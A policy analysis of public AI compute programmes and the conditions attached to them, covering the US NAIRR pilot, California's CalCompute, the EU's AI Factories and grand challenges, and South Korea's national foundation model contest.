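The task force wanted NAIRR to set an example for responsible research. It proposed an ethics board of six to eight people to help the operator write criteria for judging research proposals, emphasizing privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Every user would have to complete training on these subjects before getting access and renew it each year. The operator would publish a register of projects and give people a confidential way to report concerns about them.

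The task force proposed two security zones, an open one for ordinary research and teaching and a secure one for sensitive material such as health records. The secure zone would follow the Five Safes approach, which covers projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Under this approach, officials approve the project and the people on it, users sign security agreements, the system monitors what they do, and someone checks results before they leave the zone.

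These protections mostly concern the people whose data researchers use. They would do more to stop a careless team from leaking hospital records than to address a model that turned out to be good at breaking into computer systems, although the ethics board's remit did include AI risks. Larger requests would also get a deeper review. Staff would handle a request worth about $1,000 in under two weeks, while a panel of experts would review larger ones. The size of a request is a reasonable measure of its cost to the taxpayer, but probably a weaker measure of how dangerous the research is.

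As introduced, the CREATE AI Act goes further. It would require a process for reviewing applications and another for auditing research done with NAIRR resources, including the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of the AI systems that users develop. None of the published terms for British public compute includes an audit of this kind. The bill leaves the content of the audit to the operator and the NSF office that oversees it, so the audit could be a serious inspection or only a form to fill in.

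The pilot adopted the two-zone structure most visibly. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead NAIRR Secure, a programme that works on private and secure environments for sensitive data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology advises on testing and risk management, and the Defense Department contributes a toolkit to help users take a responsible approach.

NSF's public description of the programme mentions no ethics board, compulsory annual training or audit of finished models. Pilot projects still had some oversight, because universities run their own ethics reviews of research on people and expert reviewers can reject a reckless proposal without a special rule. But the pilot seems to have treated responsible AI more as something to help researchers with than as a condition they had to meet. That fits its purpose of getting existing resources to researchers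 quickly.

The task force also expected users to make data, code and publications from federally funded work public as far as possible. The operator and its suppliers would follow open-source principles for products developed with federal money, with an exception for small businesses in the two federal research programmes. Those small businesses, the only companies with ordinary access, would therefore have been exempt from the openness condition. The exemption is sensible if the aim is to attract startups, but it means the plan offers no evidence of whether commercial developers would accept openness in return for compute.

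### What the companies gave

By NSF's count, 28 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations committed resources during the pilot. Their contributions vary enormously in size.

| Donor | Contribution | Limits or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing | The computing is on Nvidia's own cloud platform |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, and access to models including OpenAI's | The credits are for Microsoft's Azure cloud |
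| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for its models | Research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits and AI services | At least 20 research projects |
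| Meta | Collaboration on research with its Llama models | Subject to the models' licences |
| Google | Notebook licences, data resources, help with competitions and adversarial testing of models | Google's own platforms |
| IBM | Data sets, benchmarks and expertise | Safety and trust evaluation, and scientific models |
| EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory | 100,000 GPU hours | Training a foundation model for science |

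Another partner pledged a million GPU hours, as much as the largest grant from Britain's Sovereign AI fund. The contributions with a stated dollar value add up to as much as about $57 million, including $50 million from Nvidia and Microsoft. The full total is higher, because Amazon, Google, Meta and others gave no valuation. But the donors valued their own products, presumably near list price, and the figures cover what they promised rather than what researchers used.

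For comparison, the task force wanted to spend $375 million a year on resources. Private donations therefore made a modest pilot possible but did not replace the public money in the plan. The government also contributed machines, including time on the Energy Department's Summit supercomputer. Sometimes it paid to make a private gift usable. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes a federal award for technical support to pilot users of Nvidia's cloud.

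The acceptance rule also applies to donors, in that a company gives if its benefits exceed the cost of the gift. The task force expected that partners might gain recruits, collaborations and insight from users' research. A cloud company may also gain future customers, because students who learn on its platform have a reason to stay with it. The gift can cost the company much less than its advertised value. If the credits are for machines it already runs, and it could not have sold the time to someone else, it bears only the extra cost of the work.

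Generosity may also be part of the explanation, and OpenAI's choice to direct most of its gift towards safety research and evaluations is useful to the public whatever the motive. But the arrangement puts the state in a weak bargaining position. If NSF had asked donors to let officials test their most capable models first, a company that objected could have kept its credits, and researchers would have lost more than the company did. The companies still willing to give would probably have been those with the least to fear from a test.

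### Whose conditions apply to the researcher

A pilot user may have to satisfy both a public agency and a private company. The agency decides whether the project deserves support, but the company may already have decided what subject it must address, which product it will use and how many teams can take part. A researcher could not have used Anthropic's gift to study deception in language models, for example, because the company had reserved it for work related to climate change.

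Licences and terms of use add further limits. Meta's is the only contribution from a major model developer that is explicitly subject to licences in NSF's list, but companies that provide access to their models normally apply their usual terms unless they waive them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, generally forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. This hardly affects an astronomer who uses a model to sort images, but a computer scientist who wants to train a small open model on a large one's answers may have to choose another project.

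The terms matter most to people who study the companies' own models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that the risk of account suspension or legal action discourages outsiders from testing models for dangerous flaws. It asks companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. A public programme could negotiate such a promise for all its users. It has more standing than a single doctoral student, though no more legal power over the donor.

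A company that donates access to its model through an application programming interface (API) still controls the model, which runs on the company's machines. If the company changes or retires the model, nobody can repeat earlier experiments exactly. Researchers who run an open-weight model on a federal supercomputer avoid this problem, but may be studying a less capable system. NAIRR provides both kinds of access, so donors' influence differs greatly from one project to another.

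In this part of the programme, most of the conditions are ones that companies place on researchers. NSF could refuse a donation or end a partnership, and presumably expects donors to deliver what they promised, but these are not conditions on how a company trains, tests or releases its models. The same companies also work with US national laboratories on other terms, so donating to NAIRR is only part of their relationship with the US government.

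### The proposal to share large models through NAIRR

A year before the task force finished its work, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) suggested that NAIRR should offer access to large models that others had trained, as well as chips and data. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane (2022) argued that academics would increasingly need such access. They expected companies to become less willing to let people download these models, partly for commercial reasons and partly for fear of misuse.

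Their solution was structured access, which lets outsiders use or study a model without getting a copy they could alter or pass on. NAIRR would provide the infrastructure and guard against misuse. Researchers could use their computing allowance to experiment with the models, and NAIRR would look for ways to encourage companies, universities and agencies to make their models available. Academics could then search a leading model for biases or security weaknesses without making it easy for others to repurpose it.

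The pilot carried out part of this idea by offering researchers Claude and OpenAI's models. The CREATE AI Act would make this a standing feature by requiring NAIRR, if Congress provides the money, to offer resources that include an API "providing structured access" to AI models. The obligation falls on NAIRR, so a frontier developer could refuse to supply a model, and NAIRR would still comply by offering models from somebody else.

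A developer that agreed to take part might face some duties. The task force wanted the operator to vet every resource that joined NAIRR for its effects on privacy, civil rights and equity. The bill would require resources to be reviewed for ethics and privacy concerns, and its audit process covers resources as well as research. A donated model might count as a resource and so be audited, which is the most direct way in either document that NAIRR could affect a frontier developer's own product.

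It would still be a weak route, because the natural penalty for failing would be removal from the catalogue, and the company could go on selling the same model to everyone else. It could also offer last year's model and keep its newest one out of the programme. If the infrastructure required a copy of the weights on government machines, the security risk would be another good reason to decline.

Paying for access would give the state somewhat more influence. Under the GovAI proposal, researchers could spend public compute budgets on work with the models. If some of that money went to a developer for API use, the developer would become a paid supplier, and the government could put terms in the contract, such as notice before a model is retired, protection for researchers who report flaws, or deeper access for approved safety testers. These terms would be binding and valuable for research.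 But a company would accept them only if the business were valuable enough, and OpenAI's safety credits, worth up to $1 million, suggest that academic demand on the pilot's scale would not persuade companies to accept very much.

The proposal is better judged as a way to help outsiders understand frontier models than as a way to regulate the companies. Its proponents spoke of incentives for developers rather than compulsion. Congress could require frontier developers to supply models for research, but the requirement would then come from that law, and NAIRR would only be where researchers used the models.

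### California's CalCompute

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, imposes duties on frontier developers and also provides for a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, presented CalCompute as a service for startups and academic researchers. The law calls for a consortium to design the framework and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. CalCompute is still a plan, and its provisions take effect only once the legislature funds them.

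The law requires companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These duties apply whether or not a company has asked for time on CalCompute, so a developer can't avoid them by buying its own chips.

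## The European Union's AI Factories and its two contests for large models

Like California, the European Union regulates the largest AI models by law and runs its public compute separately. The compute comes from the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which the EU created in 2018 with participating countries and private members to buy and run supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* describes the part of the network meant for AI, which consists of 19 AI Factories and 13 "antennas". Each factory is built around a supercomputer suited to AI and offers training, data and technical help. The antennas give other places remote access to the factories.

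Companies can apply to the Factories at any time and owe little in return. The EU has also held two contests, in 2023–24 and in 2026, that offered developers of large language models much more compute in exchange for openness. The second offered enough compute to make a serious attempt at a very large model and required the winner to give the weights away. Neither the British nor the American programme has made a similar offer.

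### Free for small companies, paid for large ones

The Factories' industrial track has three modes of access.

| Mode | GPU hours | Longest allocation | Time to a decision | How EuroHPC chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small amounts | 3 months | 2 working days | First come, first served |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 | 3 months | 4 working days | First come, first served |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 | 1 year | About 10 working days | Expert panel, two deadlines a month |

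According to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, from the Finnish supercomputer LUMI, all three modes are free for SMEs working on AI, including startups. Other companies can pay for what they use. The EU usually defines an SME as a business with fewer than 250 staff and with turnover or assets below a set limit. A startup can therefore lose free access if it grows to 250 staff, however little compute it uses.

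EuroHPC checks requests below the 50,000-hour threshold quickly and compares those above it with one another. Fifty thousand hours, the same amount of compute as the $100,000 grant in the earlier worked example, would keep about 23 chips busy for three months. Below the threshold, an applicant mainly has to be eligible and technically ready. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises "no competitive selection process" for the smallest requests.

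Large companies can also get free access through a separate track for AI in science, which is open to universities, public bodies and companies that take part in collaborative projects under EU research programmes. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) reserves up to 25% of EuroHPC's share of machine time for this track and up to 30% for the industrial one. Projects that already have EU research funding skip further evaluation.

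Eligibility for both tracks depends on where an applicant is located, and the policy does not mention who owns it. Applicants can come from EU member states or from countries associated with the EU's research programmes, which for the older machines include the UK, Israel and Switzerland. A frontier developer with a European subsidiary could presumably buy computing time or join a research project, so the rules would not explain its absence from the Factories.

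It would probably be lack of need. *The European Union's AI Factories* (Lemke and Schneider, 2025), a study of the first thirteen Factories for the Berlin think tank interface, concluded that the machines suit research and medium-sized models but are probably of limited use to businesses beyond prototypes and fine-tuning (adapting an existing model). The machines also run scientific simulations, and they cannot give a customer more capacity on demand as a private cloud can. JUPITER, the network's most powerful machine, in Germany, has about 24,000 advanced chips, whereas Colossus, owned by the American developer xAI, had 200,000 at the time of the study. The EU's planned AI gigafactories, with up to 100,000 chips each, would be closer to that scale.

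### What users owe, and how many there are

EuroHPC JU lists three general duties for users of the Factories. They must acknowledge the machines in related publications, contribute to events that publicise the results, and submit a report when the allocation ends. Individual calls can add other terms. None of the three duties affects which models a company trains, whether it tests them or who it sells them to. They take a startup perhaps a few days of staff time, which is trivial compared with the value of even a Fast Lane allocation.

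Startups' use of the Factories is therefore very weak evidence of which conditions they would tolerate. EuroHPC seems to have kept the burden low on purpose. In a June 2026 presentation, EuroHPC JU (2026) described the access modes as a way to give startups, growing companies and SMEs priority "with minimal administrative overhead".

The number of companies that have used the Factories is harder to establish. In January 2026, EuroHPC JU reported that it had awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021, an average of about 62,000 per project. That total covers every kind of work on its supercomputers, including climate models and drug design, and most of the period came before the Factories opened. A node is a whole server, which may contain several GPUs or none, so node hours don't convert directly into GPU hours.

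EuroHPC's total does not separate startups from universities or AI from other science. Under a 2026 funding call on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the winning bidder is to identify and collect common performance indicators for the Factories and antennas. The network apparently did not yet have a shared way to count its users or measure their results.

### The first contest, for small companies only

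The Large AI Grand Challenge opened in November 2023. AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that organises AI competitions, ran it with the European Commission and EuroHPC. Under the rules in AI4Europe's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, an entrant had to be a single SME established in an EU member state, have experience of large-scale models and propose a project for civil use only. Universities, research centres, large companies and consortia could not enter.

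Each of the four main winners received €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours on either LUMI or the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. They had 12 months to train a language model with at least 30 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. At the illustrative price of $2 an hour, the compute was worth about $4 million, though its market price would have been lower because the chips were older.

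It was enough for the task. A conventional language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, in its training data. Leonardo's chips can perform roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at 40% utilisation 2 million hours gives

2 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 9 × 10²³ operations,

and a 30-billion-parameter model could learn from

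9 × 10²³ ÷ (6 × 30 × 10⁹) ≈ 5 trillion tokens.

That is a respectable amount of text for a model of this size. The training compute is only about 9% of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the contest was for models that are large by a small company's standards but below the frontier.

In return, each winner had to publish what it had learned from the research or else make its model openly available, with a licence that covered only non-commercial uses, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. A company that published its findings could keep its weights private. One that released its model could still stop competitors from selling products based on it, a restriction that most definitions of open source do not allow. Either way, the winner kept its commercial rights and gave up far less than a company would by releasing open weights, the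 condition in the earlier example of the startup and the frontier developer.

Small companies were keen to enter. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* lists 280 registrations and 94 completed applications. Because an SME could submit one proposal for each supercomputer, slightly fewer than 94 companies may have applied. The other 186 registrations don't show that companies rejected the conditions, since some may have found they were ineligible, run out of time, or registered only to read the documents.

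The winners, announced in June 2024, were Lingua Custodia of France, which works on language technology for finance; Textgain of Belgium, which analyses hate speech; and two translation companies, Unbabel of Portugal and Tilde of Latvia. EuroHPC then allocated another 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5, in Barcelona, to the fifth-ranked proposal, from the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Most of the winners already had established businesses in which a language model would be one component.

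### What the winners released

Tilde is the clearest success. It has released TildeOpen LLM, which has more than 30 billion parameters, so it appears to have met both the size requirement and the duty to release or publish. Lemke and Schneider report that Tilde trained the model on LUMI and JUPITER. JUPITER was not among the contest's machines, so Tilde must have obtained public compute beyond the original prize.

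It is not clear whether the other four met the terms. The official accounts of the contest describe what the winners were expected to do, and AI-BOOST's progress report covers a period that ended in August 2024, about two months after the awards. It would be wrong to assume they broke the terms, because a technical paper would have satisfied the openness condition, and a company might have trained a model of the required size and published its findings without drawing much attention.

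This uncertainty limits what we can learn about conditions from the contest. The Commission obtained promises from five companies, but there is good public evidence of a delivered model from only one. A funder that wanted to know whether openness conditions work would need to publish, for each winner, the model's size, where to find the model or paper, and how much of the compute the company used. The winners presumably had to report most of this to EuroHPC anyway.

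### The second contest asks for much more

The Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026, again through AI-BOOST and EuroHPC. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) presents it as a way to close Europe's gap in the most advanced AI. The challenge called for one project to train a general-purpose model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters.

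| | Large AI Grand Challenge | Frontier AI Grand Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 2023 – June 2024 | February – June 2026 |
| Who could apply | Single SMEs established in the EU | Companies established in the EU and under EU control, with academic partners if they wished |
| Experience required | Work on large-scale models | Models with at least 100 billion parameters |
| Minimum size of model | 30 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
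| Openness | Release for non-commercial use, or publish findings | Open weights and architecture |
| Compute | 8 million GPU hours among four winners, 800,000 for a fifth | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year |
| Applications | 94 | Not announced |
| Winners | 5 | 1 |

Cineca, the Italian computing centre that hosts Leonardo, gives the fullest summary of the terms in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). A private company had to lead the project, and applicants needed expertise in all the EU's official languages. The winner had to comply with the AI Act and with "Open Science principles", which included open weights and an open architecture (the model's design), so it could no longer publish a paper instead of releasing the model.

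Applicants had two months to prepare a proposal. In its *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, encouraged its members to take part, but the experience requirement would have ruled out nearly all of them. Few European companies of any size had trained a model with 100 billion parameters.

### How much compute the winner gets

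The Commission expressed the award as a percentage, and the hours have to be estimated. Lemke and Schneider list the peak performance of the network's three largest machines in mid-2025, and JUPITER accounted for just over half of the total. The three together are therefore equivalent to about 1.9 JUPITERs. JUPITER's 24,000 chips provide 210 million hours a year, so 2.5% of the three machines comes to

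0.025 × 1.9 × 210 million ≈ 10 million hours on JUPITER's chips.

At $2 an hour, this compute is worth about $20 million and is ten times the largest grant from Britain's Sovereign AI fund. At 40% utilisation, it would supply about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, above the AI Act's threshold and about 14% of the 10²⁶ operations used as a yardstick for the British grants.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It leaves out EuroHPC's smaller machines and any it has added since, and the performance figures come from a scientific computing test that is an imperfect guide to AI training. EuroHPC also controls only part of the time on its supercomputers, because the host countries keep a share. If the 2.5% applies only to EuroHPC's part, and that part is about half, the estimate of the award would fall to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

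Even at the higher estimate, the award would not be enough to train a conventional 400-billion-parameter model on, say, 15 trillion tokens, which would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is probably one reason the Commission recommended a mixture-of-experts design, which splits a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. If a tenth of the parameters were active at a time, the same training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well within the award.

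A mixture-of-experts model can exceed 400 billion parameters with a modest amount of training, so parameter count is a poor measure of how close the project is to the frontier. *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, Marchandon's Reuters report, also points out that size alone does not determine whether a model matches the leading ones. A frontier developer with 100,000 chips could supply all the compute in the award in about four days.

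### The winner and the rule on control

On 19 June 2026, the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Its main known partner is the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large German research organisation. In *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the Commission promises an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages.

Domyn, founded in Milan in 2016 as iGenius, makes AI for banks, governments and heavy industry. *400 Billion Parameter Model*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, lists earlier Domyn models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, so the company easily met the experience requirement. Domyn is also developing its own supercomputer, Colosseum, with Nvidia chips and expects it to support models with over a trillion parameters, according to Trabucchi's *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, a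 profile in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

The winner, Domyn, is best described as a mid-sized developer that hopes to reach the frontier. It was neither a university group nor a startup without alternatives, and it probably wasn't a frontier developer, since a large parameter count does not put a company's models among the most capable of their time.

Domyn's backers include G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, and the American bank BNY, alongside European investors, according to Marchandon. The rule on control evidently allows foreign investment as long as control stays in the EU. Domyn declined to disclose details of its funding, so outsiders cannot easily check how its ownership is divided, although the Commission presumably did.

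Uljan Sharka, Domyn's chief executive, said in June 2026 that the company would release the model within a year, fully open-source and reproducible, so that governments and companies could run it on their own machines at no cost. Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026), published a month after the award, reports meetings with two European commissioners and repeats the plan but gives no results from training.

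### How many applied, and whether Mistral did

The number of applicants is unknown. The Commission's announcement names only the winner, and Domyn (2026) mentions a "Europe-wide selection process" without giving the number of proposals. Trabucchi writes that the Commission found Domyn's proposal the most convincing, which weakly suggests that there was at least one other.

It is also unknown whether Mistral applied. Mistral, a French company, is Europe's best-funded AI developer and the most obvious candidate for such a contest. Reuters mentioned it only as one of Domyn's peers in the European market. Mistral may have applied and lost, decided not to apply, or failed to meet a rule. The rule on control could matter for a company with large foreign investors, because whether it complies depends on the rights their shares carry.

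If Mistral did stay away, the openness condition is not the most likely reason. In October 2026, less than four months after the Commission chose EUROPA, Mistral launched Mistral Large 4, which ten Houten (2026) calls Europe's most powerful open AI model. A company that already publishes a leading model gives up little by promising to publish one, though it might object to the exact licence or to sharing more of its methods than usual. Mistral may have needed the compute less, since by then it had its own clusters. Entering the contest would also have taken staff time, and the model would have had to meet the Commission's specification rather than fit Mistral's product plans.

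The Commission could settle much of this by publishing the number of eligible applications and asking qualified companies why they did not apply. It had a good opportunity to ask ten days after the deadline, when its new forum of European AI developers, investors and other experts was due to hold its first meeting, according to the Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. The discussions took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the Commission promised to publish the main insights.

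### What the second contest tests

The contest shows that a commercial developer with substantial investors will accept an open-weights condition in return for public compute. The British and American programmes provide no such evidence, because neither has made companies choose between keeping their weights closed and receiving public compute. Only one acceptance is known, however, and the number of eligible companies is unknown, so the rate of acceptance cannot be calculated.

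Domyn's reasons may not apply to other companies. It sells specialised systems to regulated industries, and a free general model could advertise those systems without replacing them. The award brought benefits besides chip time. According to Marchandon, Sharka was due to meet European heads of state and thought governments would start signing agreements to supply data within weeks. In the terms of the acceptance rule, V was probably well above $20 million for Domyn, and C was well below what a company that sells access to the model itself would lose.

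Comparing the two contests does not isolate the effect of the stricter openness condition, because the Commission also made other changes between 2024 and 2026. It gave each winner more compute, raised the minimum model size, required more experience, admitted larger companies, and added the rule on control. If it turned out that only five consortia applied in 2026, compared with 94 proposals in the first contest, the experience requirement alone could explain the drop.

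We learn even less from the contest about American frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were absent because the rules barred them from leading a proposal, even through their European offices, which their American parents control. If the Commission had let them in, they would probably have declined to publish a leading model's weights in return for about four days of a large company's computing, but that is an untested prediction from the acceptance rule.

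American developers do accept some European conditions. Trabucchi lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, along with Domyn and Mistral, as signatories of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. They received no public compute for signing, but they had another incentive, because the Act applies to them whenever they offer their models in the EU.

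The contest's only clear safety condition also comes from the AI Act. The Commission required the winner to comply with the Act, which was already a legal obligation. The Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, and the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Whether these heavier duties apply to EUROPA's model may depend on how much of its allocation the consortium uses, because estimates of the award fall on either side of the threshold. Any compute Domyn added from elsewhere would also count towards the total.

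## South Korea's national foundation model project, which large companies joined

In June 2025 South Korea launched the national AI foundation model project, a contest run by the Ministry of Science and ICT to build the country's best AI model. Several of the country's largest technology companies entered. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other developers can adapt to particular tasks. The ministry wanted one that Korean companies had built themselves, and it set a target of at least 95% of the performance of leading global models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

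Asiae's *15 Teams Including Naver, LG, and Kakao Join the Independent AI Model* reports that 15 consortia had applied by 21 July 2025. Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine, LG is one of its largest industrial groups, and Kakao owns its most popular messaging app. All three could have paid for a good deal of computing themselves, so their participation doesn't fit the simplest form of adverse selection, in which startups and universities apply while wealthy companies rent or buy their own chips.

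### What the ministry offered and what it asked for

The ministry cut 15 applicants to 10 after a document review and to five after presentations, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research Team*. The five winners, announced on 4 August 2025, were teams led by Naver Cloud, the mobile operator SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI (an offshoot of a video game company) and the startup Upstage. Asiae's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* names Kakao, the telecoms company KT and the startup Motif Technologies among the unsuccessful applicants.

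The teams could receive GPUs, data and support for recruiting researchers. Asiae's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected for National AI Foundation* puts the budget at 200 billion won, or about $150 million.

In return, the teams had to develop their own models instead of adapting a foreign one. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) quotes the ministry praising teams that "seek to build foundation models from scratch". That phrase was less clear than it sounds, and it caused most of the trouble that followed.

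The ministry also wanted open models. The Korea Times reports that the teams proposed open-source policies that would let other companies use their models commercially, and according to Asiae's headline, those policies earned high scores in the selection. Openness was therefore partly something applicants offered in order to win. A contest like this can get more from companies than a fixed condition, because an applicant who offers the minimum may lose to one who offers more. This works only if enough companies want to win, as they did in 2025.

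The ministry planned to drop one team every six months until two remained, according to Asiae's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams*. This was the most unusual condition, since none of the British, American or European schemes publicly ranks its recipients and then removes the weakest. A startup that is eliminated loses the chips, while a well-known company also risks having the government announce that its AI is worse than its rivals'.

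### Who needed the chips

In the first stage, two of the five teams (SK Telecom and Naver Cloud) were to provide leased GPUs to the other three (Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research) until early 2026, according to *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. The summary also lists 10 billion won of shared data sets and 2.8 billion won for each team to collect specialised data.

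| Team leader | Chips in the first stage | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | Supplied them to others | Out since January 2026 |
| SK Telecom | Supplied them to others | In the third stage |
| LG AI Research | Received them | In the third stage |
| NC AI | Received them | Out since January 2026 |
| Upstage | Received them | In the third stage |
| Motif Technologies | Not yet in the project | Joined in 2026, out since August |

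SK Telecom and Naver Cloud had enough chips to rent some out, so free computing can't have been what first drew them. Their share of the data money was also small, at 2.8 billion won (about $2 million). The rental business may have been worth more, though a company could perhaps have won it without entering the contest. A rich parent company does not guarantee a large stock of GPUs. LG AI Research, for example, took the state's chips, as the two smaller companies did.

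By the third stage, SK Telecom was also taking the government's GPUs. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026), an account of the ministry's August 2026 briefing, reports that each of the three remaining teams would get around 1,000 GPUs for six months. The ministry valued this at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team.

A thousand chips running for six months provide about 4.4 million GPU hours, more than four times the largest grant from Britain's Sovereign AI fund. If they are Nvidia B200s, which the ministry supplied for another programme that year, each can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and at 40% utilisation a team gets

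4.4 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the EU AI Act's threshold and about the same as the higher estimate for the winner of the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, but Korea gave it to three teams at once. An offer of this size is useful even to a telecoms company with its own data centres.

### What "from scratch" turned out to mean

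The five teams presented their first models in Seoul on 30 December 2025, and within days people were arguing about whether the models were really Korean. Every developer borrows something, because the basic designs and much of the software are public. The contest needed to distinguish between learning from foreign work and relying on it, but the ministry had not defined the difference precisely enough.

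Upstage faced a public claim that its model derived from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu. It showed its training records to outside experts in response and stayed in the contest. The case against Naver Cloud was harder to answer, because its model used an image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models, including the weights Alibaba had already trained. An image encoder turns a picture into numbers a language model can use. Naver argued that the encoder was a standard part and that the core of the model was its own.

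In January 2026 the ministry decided that a team could use a published design but had to train the weights itself from scratch. It removed Naver Cloud for not meeting this requirement, although Naver's scores were high enough for it to stay. It removed NC AI for low scores.

The ministry's position is defensible, since trained weights are the expensive part of a model and the part a foreign supplier could stop updating. But the ministry decided what the condition meant only after the teams had done the work. Naver probably thought it was agreeing to a looser condition when it accepted the offer in 2025.

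This is also the clearest case so far of a government enforcing a condition against a large company. The Korean ministry inspected the models and expelled one of the country's best-known developers, whereas the official accounts of Europe's first contest do not make clear whether most winners released or published anything. The condition concerned national independence rather than safety, as using an encoder from Alibaba does not obviously make a model more dangerous.

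### The place that large companies declined

The ministry had planned to eliminate one team but eliminated two, so it reopened a place. The eliminated teams and the unsuccessful applicants from 2025 could all apply. 박 (2026) mentions this additional selection after the first evaluation in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*.

Naver Cloud and NC AI both said they would not apply, and Kakao did not apply either. The only two applicants were teams led by the startups Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs, and Motif's team won.

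These count as proper refusals because the companies were eligible, knew the offer in detail, and turned it down. The field of applicants also looks much more like textbook adverse selection than the 2025 field did. The contest attracted both conglomerates and startups when it was new, but only startups applied when the ministry offered one place to latecomers, who would have less time to catch up and knew that other teams had been publicly eliminated.

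The chips were still on offer and the main conditions were much the same, so the change was most likely about reputation. A company that had just lost could gain little prestige by re-entering, and a second failure would have been worse than the first. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, quotes Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, admitting that the contest "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated". Ryu thought this was unavoidable because the government had too few resources to support everyone.

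Naver may have had a more practical reason. To meet the ministry's definition, it would have had to replace the encoder and retrain the model, perhaps taking resources away from work for its own customers. The stricter reading of "from scratch" made compliance harder, and the stigma also made the prize less valuable. It is difficult to tell from outside how much each mattered to Naver.

Naver and Kakao declined another round of this contest but still sought other state support. In September 2026, a consortium led by Naver Cloud won a government project to build a model for cybersecurity (The Korea Herald, *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, 2026). A few days earlier, at the end of August, the ministry had chosen teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao from six applicants for "AI for All", which will give the public free AI services. The operators will receive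 512 Nvidia B200 chips in 2026 and help with the cost of the service later (Nam, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, 2026). Large Korean companies seem quite willing to take public compute with duties attached.

### How the best-scoring model lost

On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif after one round and advanced LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, even though Motif's model had scored highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark that combines results from many tests. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the scores as 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG.

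The scoring system explains how this could happen. According to 안's account of the briefing, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' opinions for 25. The international index made up only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, according to the same account. If the ministry converted the index proportionally, Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage was worth 2.5 points. The gap between first and last place in the user evaluation was five points.

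Ryu explained that Motif's model rated lower for usability (정, 2026, *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*). He also said at the same briefing that no single category had been decisive. Motif asked for its detailed scores and filed an objection, which the ministry rejected in September.

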